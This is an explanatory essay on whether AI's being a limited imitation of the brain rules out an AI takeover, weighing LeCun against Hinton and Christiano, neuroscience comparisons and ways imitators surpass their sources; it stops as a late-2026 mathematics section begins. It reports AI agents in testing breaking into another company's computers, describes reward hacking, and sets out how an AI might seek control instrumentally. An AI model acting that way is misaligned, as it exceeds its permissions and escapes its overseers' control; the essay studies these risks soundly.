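# Whether AI systems are limited imitations of the human brain and so cannot take over

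## The argument and the view against it

The imitation argument is that artificial intelligence (AI) cannot take control from people because it is a limited copy of human thinking. Its defenders disagree about what AI lacks that it would need to take over. Some say it lacks an understanding of the physical world, others a living body with its own survival at stake, and others a kind of complexity that no computer program can reproduce. Opponents answer that the danger of an AI system depends on what it can do and what goals it ends up pursuing, and that neither has to develop the way it does in humans.

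The worry that AI could take over is older than the technology. In the 1960s, the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" that would outdo any person at every intellectual activity, as CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* recounts. The worry reached the US Congress in September 2026, two months after AI systems being tested at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the computers of another AI company, Hugging Face.

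### The dispute in autumn 2026

Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on the neural networks behind today's AI. LeCun is the only one of the three who is not deeply worried about AI. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), an interview that Fortune published on 1 October, quotes him as having "zero concerns" about that summer's incidents. He blamed the engineers for building leaky test environments and said the AI systems inside them did "exactly what they've been asked to do".

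LeCun went further in Seoul on 12 October, calling an AI takeover of the world science fiction and saying current AI is not smart enough to control humanity, Park (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* for the South Korean outlet iNews24. He said that outside mathematics and software, current AI replays knowledge that people have already built up. He added that progress comes gradually and in many fields at once, so no AI with superhuman powers could appear suddenly and rule.

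The exception for mathematics soon looked larger. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself everywhere without a human, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and he called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence" (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026).

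Hinton and Paul Christiano argued the opposite in Toronto that same month, at a lecture series named after Hinton. Christiano helped invent a standard method for training chatbots, led safety work at the US government's main AI agency and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In the first lecture, on 9 November, he said he sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and meaningful risk even within six to 12 months (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Hinton said that being intelligent and "wanting what we want" are very different things (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

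The estimates in this debate refer to different events. Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Max Tegmark of MIT told CBS News that the chance of losing control in the next few decades is far above 50% if nobody restrains a race to build billions of superintelligent robots. Christiano's "coin flip" also assumes that developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He expects them to be slower and the risk to be lower, though still exceptionally high. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he had in September estimated the probability of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, and had called both numbers personal judgements. He told the Toronto audience that he has no quantitative model to derive a number from.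 When he calls the risk high, he therefore does not necessarily mean that a catastrophe is more likely than not.

### How developers train and run current AI

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum and passes the result to other units. Training changes the weights a little at a time so that the network's output comes closer to a target.

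A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and puts out a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its first stage of training, pretraining, uses text that already exists, so that the right answer is always at hand: it is the token that in fact followed. For a text of N tokens the error is

error = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token *t*, given all the tokens before it)

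where p is the probability that the model gave to the true token. A model that gave it a probability of 0.5 incurs an error of about 0.69 at that point, and one that gave it 0.01 an error of about 4.6. A program then computes, for each weight, which small change would reduce the error, makes the change and moves on to the next batch of text. LeCun puts the usual quantity at 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which a person would need some hundreds of thousands of years to read, as CafeF's *Lấy ví dụ về một đứa trẻ 4 tuổi, "Bố già AI"* reports. People wrote most of that text. When critics describe a language model as an imitator, pretraining is the part of the process that fits the description best.

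Developers then train the model further, and much of this training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a procedure scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Christiano helped invent, the scores are based on people's ratings of the model's answers. In mathematics and programming, they can come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. This stage trains the model to score highly, so resembling human text matters only insofar as it raises the score.

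LeCun and the Toronto speakers disagree sharply about this further training. LeCun said in Seoul that developers can tune a language model not to give dangerous answers. Hinton and Christiano regard RLHF as a stopgap, because it rewards answers that people like, and a system can produce those without pursuing what its designers intended. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Both sides accept that this happens. Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel rejects the takeover scenarios outright, but in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) he accepts reward hacking as a real problem and compares it to teachers drilling pupils for the exam at the expense of understanding.

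An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. A program gives the model a task, and the model outputs text containing a command, for instance to search the web, run code or send a message. The program carries out the command and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or some limit stops it. Many copies can work side by side and exchange messages. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026). In such a loop, a model that could otherwise only produce text for somebody to read can change files, spend money or enter other computers, over hundreds of steps that no person has individually requested.

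### What counts as a takeover

From here on, "takeover" means that AI systems gain control over decisive parts of society and people can no longer take it back. Christiano defines it similarly, as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth as humans do today, and anyone who wanted to stop them, even the US president, would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

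A takeover, unlike a break-in that a company discovers and repairs, leaves people unable to recover control. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* reports that Christiano considers the harm from the Hugging Face case and similar events very small in scale. A takeover also need not cause extinction. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon after, but he would call it a takeover even if everyone survived, because human self-determination would have ended.

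The definition also leaves out a seizure of power by people who use obedient AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, fears that outcome too, in which superintelligent systems answer to "a tiny handful of people". The imitation argument is no reason to dismiss this risk, because an AI with no goals of its own would not prevent such a seizure and might even be the best tool for it.

### The argument in premises

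Different defenders stress different parts of the imitation argument. Put together, the parts run as follows.

1. Current AI imitates human cognition.
2. The imitation leaves out something essential, which more of the same training cannot supply.
3. Without it, a system can neither (a) become able enough to overpower people nor (b) have goals of its own to pursue against them.
4. A takeover would require both the ability and the goals.

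Therefore AI cannot take over.

Part (a) of the argument is about capability, meaning what a system can reliably do, however it works internally. Part (b) is about goals.

LeCun's remark about replaying human knowledge is a version of the first premise that makes an exception for mathematics and software. Jaeger (2023) calls what present systems do "algorithmic mimicry" and contrasts it with the natural agency of living things. The Live Science opinion article *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* compares the public to early humans in front of a mirror, who imagine a mind behind the glass and then fear it.

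The defenders disagree about what the imitation leaves out. LeCun names a grasp of the physical world, and he has founded a company, AMI Labs, to build "world models" that would supply it, as Dina (2026) describes in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. The entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith point to the mind's complexity, which they believe no computer can emulate. Heylighen points to autopoiesis, the continuous self-production by which a living thing makes and maintains its own parts. An organism that stops doing this dies, so some things are good for it and others bad, which gives it goals. A language model produces outputs for other people and takes its goals from their prompts. *The Selfish Machine* summarises a related argument by LeCun that a machine that did not evolve has no reason to want dominance.

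The logic is simple, and it favours the defenders. Write T for takeover, C for sufficient capability and G for goals of the system's own. The fourth premise is then

T → (C and G)

and it follows that if either C or G is impossible, so is T. The third premise, with its "neither … nor", is stronger than the conclusion requires. A defender can give up one branch entirely and still win on the other. Heylighen comes near to doing so: he allows that by some measures AI may already be more intelligent than humans, and rests his case on the goals branch. Landgrebe and Smith rest theirs on capability. An opponent has to answer both. The same holds for degrees of belief, since the probability of T can be no higher than that of C or of G, whichever is lower. Someone who gives AI a 10% chance of ever becoming able enough should put takeover at 10% or less, whatever they believe about goals.

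However, having two branches strengthens the argument less than it might seem to. Where both depend on AI lacking the same ingredient, evidence that AI can acquire that ingredient or do without it weakens both.

A harder problem is that the phrase "goals of its own" has two meanings, and the argument needs to use the same one throughout. It can mean goals that originate in the system, as hunger originates in an animal, or whatever the system steers towards in practice, wherever that came from. The goals branch is most persuasive on the narrower meaning, but the fourth premise then becomes doubtful, because an AI might take control to carry out a task that people gave it. The fourth premise is plausible on the wider meaning, but the goals branch then has to show that AI agents do not really steer towards anything, which is difficult to maintain about systems that work through long tasks and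 find ways round obstacles.

LeCun and Hinton draw opposite conclusions from similar descriptions of AI systems. LeCun finds it reassuring that the agents did what they had been asked. Hinton said in September that the systems' main concern is "to achieve whatever goal you give them", and he gave this as a reason for alarm.

### The view against it

Hinton gives the example of an AI asked to reducing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best method is to get rid of people. A smarter one, he allows, would see that the people who set the task wanted a better world. But a system could understand what people meant without caring about it, and he thinks even a well-meaning system that was far more intelligent than people would often take control from them "because that's the way to get stuff done". Control is then an instrumental goal, something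 a system pursues because it helps to achieve something else. A system could therefore seek control even if nobody had built it to want power and it resented no one.

Set out with the same care as the argument it opposes, the view comes to this.

1. Whether AI systems could take over depends on what they can get done and on what they in fact pursue.
2. A system can get something done by a process quite unlike the human one.
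3. A system can steer towards an outcome without wanting it as a person or an animal wants things.
4. Present training increases capability and gives developers no sure way of settling what a system will pursue.

Therefore a system's unlikeness to people is no guarantee against takeover.

An AI system may resemble people in mechanism (how it works inside), in behaviour, or in motives. A chatbot converses much like a person, but this tells us little about its mechanism or motives. The two camps agree more than one would expect about how different these systems are from people. Hinton told Channel 4 News that developers are creating "alien beings" (quoted in Kennedy, 2026, *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*), and Heylighen would probably accept the adjective. Heylighen infers from the difference that AI lacks the motives behind human conquest, while Hinton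 infers that people cannot count on AI to share their concerns.

Bengio, the third winner of the 2018 prize, makes the point about goals without a theory of where they come from. He said in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* that intelligence can serve very bad ends, whether those of people or of the AI itself. The sceptical article in Live Science partly supports this view. Its main concern is incomplete intelligences with narrow objectives and access to critical infrastructure, which "don't know any better". Systems that fall short of the human mind could therefore be dangerous without imitating it any better than they do now.

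The opposing view concludes only that the imitation argument does not rule out a takeover, so one can accept it and still think takeover very unlikely. Christiano's claim of high risk within three years also requires that capability will rise fast enough, that the systems' goals will bring them into conflict with people, and that precautions will fail. Refuting the imitation argument would not establish any of these. If Christiano's forecast failed, that would not show that the imitation argument is right, because a takeover might still be possible after 2029.

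The two sides also look for different evidence. Those who think AI systems lack something essential examine how the systems work and how they came to be, and they can always count a successful performance as better mimicry. The opposing side treats performance as the evidence. Christiano, for example, cites a test built on freelance jobs of about 10 hours each. AI systems did acceptable work in about 40% of cases by November 2026, up from under 2% a year earlier. This doesn't show whether the systems understand the jobs, but it bears directly on the capability branch, which is a claim about what they can get done.

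### Three strengths of "cannot"

"AI cannot take over" can mean that no machine ever could, that machines of the present kind could not, or that today's machines cannot yet. People on both sides switch between these meanings, even though evidence for one often doesn't support another.

Landgrebe and Smith (2025) take the "cannot ever" position in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, arguing that AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. When the first edition appeared, Smith said that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of the calculus (University at Buffalo, *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world*, 2022). This comparison weakens the case for "ever", since mathematics has had revolutions before. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence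 Impossible?*, objects that the book shows at most a practical impossibility with current mathematical techniques, not a logical one. If he is right, their argument supports only the next weaker position.

Heylighen's argument falls mainly under "cannot with this technology". His central claim is that language models as such have no autonomous goals, because they do not produce and maintain themselves. He also argues more generally, from the limits of computation, against the idea that any real intelligence would converge on goals such as gaining power. Jaeger takes a similar position, but calls true agency in artificial systems extremely unlikely, where others call it impossible. A claim about a particular technology holds only while the technology fits the claim's description of it. It may be true of a model that answers prompts but false of the same model running in an agent's loop, or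 of a model that has had much more reinforcement learning.

LeCun is harder to place, because he holds "cannot with this technology" about language models but only "cannot yet" about AI in general. At Sciences Po in Paris on 16 September, he said language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence. Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, "les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine"* (2026) reports that in the same talk he granted that an intelligence superior to ours will probably emerge eventually, though not in the next three years, and said that only such an intelligence could bring the dangers others warn of. The reporter inferred that the world models LeCun hopes to build would then be the ones to worry about.

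Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute also told CBS News in September that today's systems are "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans. The claim that AI cannot yet take over is the easiest of the three to defend at any given moment, and it needs no premise about imitation, but it could stop being true as AI improves. LeCun expects no superior intelligence within three years, while Christiano sees a high risk of takeover in the same period, so they disagree most sharply about how fast capabilities will advance. If AI does become capable enough to take over, the case against a takeover would have to rest on LeCun's view that a machine has no reason to want power.

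## In what sense AI copies the brain

The imitation argument starts from the premise that current AI imitates human cognition. This can mean that engineers copy the brain itself (its cells, their wiring and the rules by which they learn) or that they copy what people write, say and do. A system could copy one closely and the other hardly at all.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thinks language models copy what human brains produce. In an interview that the programmer Simon Willison excerpts on his weblog, Karpathy said that evolution made animal brains, whereas developers train models "by imitation of humans" and of the data people have put on the internet. The blogger lnebres, in *speaking with ghosts*, quotes an October 2025 post in which Karpathy calls the models "a kind of statistical distillation of humanity's documents". Neural networks nevertheless get their name and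 basic unit from an attempt to copy the brain itself.

### The artificial neuron

That attempt began in 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the nervous system in terms of logic. They treated each neuron, or brain cell, as a device that is either on or off, and argued that a network of them could do simple calculations with true and false statements. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) recounts that they wanted to explain the brain and laid the foundation for artificial intelligence by accident.

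Take an artificial neuron with three inputs, where 1 means that the sending cell is on and 0 that it is off. The inputs are 1, 0 and 1. Each arrives through a connection with its own strength, or weight, and the weights are 0.5, −0.4 and 0.3. The neuron multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results:

(1 × 0.5) + (0 × −0.4) + (1 × 0.3) = 0.8

The artificial neuron has a threshold of 0.6. Its weighted inputs add up to 0.8, so it fires and outputs a 1. If the second input had also been on, its negative weight would have lowered the sum to 0.4, and the neuron would have stayed off. A negative weight thus works like an inhibitory connection in the brain, through which one cell makes another less likely to fire.

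McCulloch and Pitts set the connections themselves, so their networks could not learn. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, added learning in the late 1950s with a machine he named the perceptron. In modern notation, his rule changes each weight after a mistake:

new weight = old weight + rate × (right answer − output) × input

Suppose the neuron above should have stayed off, and the rate is 0.2. The right answer minus the output is −1, so the first weight falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and the third from 0.3 to 0.1. The second doesn't change, because its input was 0. With the same inputs, the neuron now reaches only 0.4 and stays off.

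Artificial networks took mainly three ideas from the brain: cells send one another signals through connections of different strengths, a cell responds when it receives enough signal, and learning changes the strengths. Later designers moved further from biology for engineering reasons. They replaced the on-off threshold with functions that respond gradually, because their training method has to calculate how a small change in a connection's strength, or weight, would change the output. That method, backpropagation, starts from the error at the output and works back through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to it.

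Stone (2024), in *AI versus the human brain*, writes that researchers generally consider backpropagation an implausible way for brains to learn. Fodor, in *We’re told AI neural networks ‘learn’ the way humans do*, explains that it would need external signals that the brain does not have. Some researchers have proposed variants that a brain could use, but Fodor knew of no evidence that brains use them. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, has even less to do with biology. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, write that its circuits are designed for parallel processing on graphics chips.

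### What a brain does besides

A real neuron does much more than add and compare. Its voltage changes continuously, and its firing rate depends on recent inputs as well as current ones. Stone points out that an artificial neuron keeps no memory of earlier inputs. A language model makes up for this by computing each new token from all the text before it.

Most neurons signal to each other by releasing chemicals, some of which spread through whole regions and change how cells respond for minutes or longer. In *The brain is not a computer*, the philosopher Dorothea Olkowski argues that this signalling is too complex, too slow and too closely tied to the body to reduce to yes-or-no logic. Her larger claim is about consciousness. Current artificial neural networks leave this chemistry out, but whether a computer could reproduce it in principle is a separate question.

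Brains also rewire themselves throughout life, growing some connections and removing others. In an artificial network, the designers usually decide which units connect to which, and training changes only the weights. Developers normally freeze the weights too once a model is in use, so whatever it picks up during a task stays in the text it is processing or in files it has saved.

Stone says a brain stays active when a conversation ends, while a chatbot stops, and he compares the chatbot to a brick. This was a fair description of a chatbot in 2024. It fits an AI agent less well, because an agent runs the model in a loop that can keep it working for hours with nobody talking to it. The network still has no activity of its own between inputs, but for practical purposes the loop makes up for much of this.

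The brain and AI systems also differ in size. Stone says the human brain has 86 billion neurons with about 7,000 connections each, or about 600 trillion connections in total. He reckons that this is 300 times as many as in GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, which would give GPT-4 about 2 trillion. But a connection between living cells is more complicated than the single number that represents a connection in a computer, and Stone doubts that ability depends only on size.

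### Training data and energy

Language models need far more language than people do. LeCun puts a typical model's training data at 20 to 30 trillion tokens. A token averages roughly three-quarters of an English word, so the midpoint of 25 trillion tokens is about 19 trillion words. A child who hears 20,000 words a day, a generous assumption, hears 73 million by the age of ten, and the model trains on about 260,000 times as many. Even 80 years at that rate would come to only 584 million words, about a thirty-thousandth of the model's text. *Language and Thought* (2025) likewise states that models train on orders of magnitude more language than anyone encounters in a lifetime.

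The gap has grown quickly. Fodor gives a figure of 400 billion words for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Reading that many words at 150 a minute, without a break, would take about 5,000 years. The 19 trillion words are nearly 50 times as many.

Words are only part of what a child takes in, however. LeCun prefers to count bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 2 megabytes a second, the child has received

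16,000 × 3,600 × 2 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

through the eyes. Thirty trillion tokens at about 3 bytes each come to 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes, which is close to the same amount. On this count the child has had no less data than the model, but data of a very different kind.

The brain also learns using far less energy. It runs on about 20 watts, or about 3,150 kilowatt-hours by the age of 18. David Patterson and colleagues estimated in 2021 that training GPT-3 had taken 1,287,000 kilowatt-hours, about 400 times as much. Later models have used much more computation, so the ratio for a current one is probably higher. However, developers train a model once and can then run as many copies as they have chips for, while every person has to learn to read from the beginning. Networks use energy inefficiently when they learn, but we can't tell from that how much they can do once trained.

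### Networks that predict brain activity

Despite these differences, researchers have found surprising similarities between the activity inside a network and activity in a brain. They usually test for these by giving a person and a network the same sentences and recording the activity in both. They use part of the data to find the weighted sum of the network's units that best matches each brain measurement, then check how well those sums predict the brain's response to sentences they held back.

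*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) applied this test to 43 language models and three sets of brain recordings. The best model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-2, predicted close to 100% of what was predictable in two of the sets and 32% in the third. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict the brain recordings better (a correlation of 0.44). The researchers took this as evidence that human language comprehension relies on prediction.

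"Close to 100%" is relative to a ceiling. Because brain recordings are noisy, Schrimpf and colleagues divided each model's score by the highest correlation they thought any model could reach. For the two sets that GPT-2 predicted best, the ceilings were 0.32 and 0.17. A perfect score on the first therefore means a correlation of 0.32 between predicted and measured activity, or only about a tenth of the raw variation (0.32² ≈ 0.10). Such measurements could miss large differences between brain and model. Untrained networks with random weights also scored well above chance, so part of the match doesn't come from anything the models learned about language.

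Further studies have also found a match between language models and brain activity. *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (2026) extends it to conversation, where language models predicted brain activity both when people spoke and when they listened. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found it in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French.

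The meaning of the match is much less clear. If brains and models matched because both predict upcoming words, the layers of a model that fit the brain best should be those where prediction matters most. The cross-lingual study did not find that pattern, and it concludes that the match is more robust than previously thought but less informative about shared computation. Brains and models may match simply because both keep track of what words mean. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) cites a more damaging reanalysis by Feghhi and colleagues of brain recordings that Schrimpf and colleagues had used. The reanalysis found that simple features, such as how close together in time people had read two sentences, could account for much of the models' success.

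### The York study

The usual test also doesn't penalize a network for containing much that the brain lacks, because the weighted sums can leave out whatever doesn't help the prediction. Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar of York University in Toronto therefore ran the test in reverse as well, measuring how well brain activity predicts the units of a network.

The experiment concerned vision, which researchers can study by recording directly from neurons in monkeys. *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025), an early account of the experiment, describes recordings from 288 sites in two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a region that primates use to recognise objects. The monkeys saw 1,320 images and had to tell two kinds of object apart in each of 45 tasks. Eighty people supplied data on human performance. The four networks ranged from AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current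 boom, to a vision transformer. *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), York University's press release for the finished study, lists ten kinds of object, including bears, chairs and faces, which make 45 pairs, matching the number of tasks. It also mentions 300 further images that showed the same objects in other forms, such as outlines and drawings.

The networks did well at the usual test, which is predicting neurons' responses from the networks' units. *Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025), the preprint of a paper that Nature Machine Intelligence published in March 2026, reports that they explained about 50% of the variance in those responses. But many of the networks' units responded to the images in ways that the neural recordings could not predict. The units that the recordings could predict were better at predicting which objects people and monkeys would confuse.

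The 288 recorded sites are a tiny sample of the brain, so a unit without a counterpart there might have one elsewhere. Muzellec and Kar partly address this by using each monkey's neurons to predict the other's. These samples are equally sparse, and prediction worked about as well in both directions, so the method alone does not explain the imbalance. Still, the result shows only that some features of these networks have no simple counterpart in the recorded region, not that they have none anywhere in the brain. It also concerns vision networks and does not automatically apply to language models.

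A second Toronto team found the same imbalance in different data, from 168 recording sites and 3,200 images. In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski, 2026), the neurons explained only 12% of the variance in the network's units. When the team trained the network to concentrate its activity in fewer independent patterns, the figure rose to 29%, although the network became somewhat worse at predicting the neurons. How closely a network resembles a brain therefore depends partly on how its developers train it.

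*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes a strict standard for similarity in mechanism: a model should differ from a brain no more than one brain differs from another. The networks in the York study fail it, because prediction worked equally well in both directions between two monkeys but not between the networks and the monkeys. The same paper notes that the brain is not necessarily the upper limit of intelligence, so a model could fail this standard and still be very capable.

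### Whether unlikeness limits ability

In object recognition, the most accurate networks are no longer the most brain-like, which suggests that being unlike the brain does not hold networks back. Linsley and colleagues compared networks' accuracy at naming objects in photographs, on a standard test called ImageNet, with how well they predict the activity of neurons in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex. More accurate networks were also more brain-like up to about 70% accuracy, after which the relationship reversed. In a separate comparison of hundreds of networks, 111 matched human accuracy and four exceeded it, but a 2023 network with superhuman accuracy was no more brain-like than one from 2019.

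Some of this accuracy may be less impressive than it looks. Linsley and colleagues found that the most accurate networks relied on things people mostly ignore, such as background textures and watermarks. A network that recognises an object by the watermark on the photograph will fail when the watermark is gone. But such shortcuts limit how far a particular ability extends, which developers can test directly without comparing the network to a brain.

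Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, found evidence on the other side. They trained small language models to become worse at predicting brain scans while staying equally good at predicting text. The scans came from people reading a chapter of Harry Potter or a set of true-life stories. For comparison, they trained other copies of the models the same way but with the scans in scrambled order. On more than 200 tests of grammar, meaning and reasoning, the less brain-like models did worse overall, though the results for GPT-2 were weak or inconsistent. Models trained to be more brain-like did better than the comparison copies.

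Merlin and Toneva conclude that a model must resemble the brain to be competent with language. A simpler explanation is that the information in a model that predicts a reader's brain activity is largely about the text's grammar and meaning. Removing it would hurt performance on tests of grammar and meaning, whether or not the model processes that information as a brain does. The largest model tested also had only about a billion weights. The experiment does suggest that a system good at language will share some of the brain's information about language, but this is a much weaker requirement than sharing the brain's mechanism.

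Stone's article shows how risky it is to infer what a system can't do from how it works. Its account of how networks differ from brains still holds. But Stone also argued in 2024 that predicting the next word could not provide the problem-solving abilities of a general intelligence, and cited ChatGPT's confusion about whether a theorem could be false. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude, a language model. The proof shows that the confusion about theorems was not a sign of a fixed limit, though it doesn't make Claude a general intelligence.

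The usual comparison, which Karpathy's post also uses, is that AI may be to animals as planes are to birds. An aeroplane has no feathers and does not flap its wings, but it flies faster than any bird and carries far more. Copying only some features of a bird does not prevent it from crossing an ocean.

The analogy with birds and aeroplanes shows that a machine can work differently from its natural model and still do the same thing, but it is weak evidence about AI. The same laws of lift apply to a bird's wing and an aeroplane's, so engineers could work out which features of the bird they needed. They have no comparable theory of intelligence for working out which features of the brain they can leave out, and one of the missing features might turn out to be essential. To show that, a defender of the imitation argument would have to name the feature and the ability that depends on it, and explain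 why training could not supply that ability some other way, rather than just list differences between AI and the brain.

Flight is also a single, easily measured ability. Aeroplanes still cannot land on a twig or find their own fuel. Similarly, an AI system could outdo people at mathematics but remain worse than a teenager at learning to drive, a weakness LeCun complains about. Which of these gaps matter depends on what a takeover would require.

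The analogy between aeroplanes and birds applies better to copying the brain than to copying what the brain produces. Nobody builds an aeroplane from recordings of birds in flight, but developers build language models from records of human thought. If imitation limits AI, the limit is more likely to come from those records than from the biology AI lacks.

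## Whether an imitation can surpass what it imitates

The simplest form of the capability branch holds that a system trained on what people have written can at best equal those people, as a student who only copies a teacher's answers will repeat the teacher's mistakes. If so, AI could match the best human experts but never surpass them, which would rule out the far superior intelligence that Hinton fears. It would not remove all danger, because a company could still run thousands of copies of such an expert at once.

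Under certain conditions the claim is true. Suppose that *m* experts answer the same questions, and that a model learns to give each answer exactly as often as the group does. The model's average score then equals the average of theirs:

model's score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ) / m

A model whose performance is the average of the experts it imitates cannot beat the best of them, because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. This limit does not apply if the model favours the group's most common answer, if the experts wrote about different subjects, or if later training rewards the model for something other than resembling them. Developers normally build and run language models under all three conditions.

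### Averaging out individual errors

Take five judges who each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time and whose errors are independent. A majority vote is right whenever at least three of them are right, which happens with probability

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

The group does better than any of its members, and with 101 such judges the majority would be right more than 99.99% of the time.

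The gain shrinks when the judges share their errors. Suppose that on half the questions all five rely on the same textbook, which is right 70% of the time. They are right or wrong together on those questions, so the majority's accuracy falls to 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 84% = 77%. More judges would help only on the other half, and could not raise the total above 85%. Voting lowers accuracy when most people hold the same misconception. If each of five independent judges is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time.

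A language model's probabilities already reflect how often people gave each answer, so this kind of vote needs no separate count. Before picking an answer, the program that runs the model raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is a setting called temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the players in a model's training data chose three chess moves 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move as often as the players did. At 0.5, the program squares the probabilities, and the rescaled shares are about 78%, 20% and 2%. Close to zero, the model nearly always plays the most popular move, so blunders that every player makes occasionally, but in different positions, almost disappear.

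In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved that low-temperature sampling can make a model better than all the experts who produced its training data. They also trained a transformer to predict moves from transcripts of chess games, with no reward for winning, and it sometimes played better than every player in the data. Low-temperature sampling does not correct mistakes that all the players make, because the most common move is then the wrong one.

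### Combining what different people know

A model can also surpass each of its sources while copying all of them faithfully. A heart specialist might be right about hearts 90% of the time and about kidneys 50% of the time, while a kidney specialist has the opposite strengths. On an even mix of heart and kidney questions, each would score 70%. If each writes only about their own subject, a model that copies both would score 90% on the same mix.

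Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this "skill selection" and call the averaging of errors "skill denoising". They add "skill generalization", in which a model goes beyond what any of its sources could do, for example by linking facts that came from different people. They studied all three by simulating experts who each generated text from their own part of a network of facts. Several kinds of diversity in the data helped the model outdo the experts.

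Such links can be worth finding. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of medical papers linked fish oil to thinner blood, while another linked Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, to thicker blood. The two groups of papers hardly cited each other, so Swanson could propose fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's just from reading both. A model trained on most of the published literature has far more such pairs to draw on than any reader.

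The human origin of a system's knowledge doesn't limit what the system can do with it, though a sceptic can fairly reply that a combination of human knowledge is still human knowledge.

### Learning from a checker

Reinforcement learning can take a system beyond what people know, as long as success is determined by something other than human opinion. The classic case is AlphaGo Zero, a program by the AI company DeepMind that plays the board game Go. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, learned first from human games and then from playing itself, and beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. David Silver and colleagues gave AlphaGo Zero only the rules and no human games (*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, 2017).

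AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and played against itself. Before each move, a search used its neural network's suggestions to explore how the game might continue, and usually settled on a better move than the network alone would have chosen. Training then adjusted the network to favour the moves the search had found and to predict the winner more accurately. A better network made the next search stronger, which gave the network better moves to learn from. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

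Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within a day of training.

AlphaGo Zero didn't learn by imitating people, so it can't show by itself that an imitator can surpass what it imitates. The original AlphaGo is closer to today's language models, which also start from human examples and then train against a score. Go is also unusually easy to check, since the rules determine a winner at the end of every game. Even in Go, a program that plays better than people overall may still play worse in some positions. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a strategy that beat KataGo, a superhuman program trained through self-play, in more than 97% of games. Human experts could learn the strategy and use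 it themselves.

### The mathematics of late 2026

Famous open problems are a good test of whether a model can surpass the people it imitates, because no one has written down a solution for it to copy. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 such problems, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) recounts in *Open No More*. Three results that followed in November and December differ in how much people contributed.

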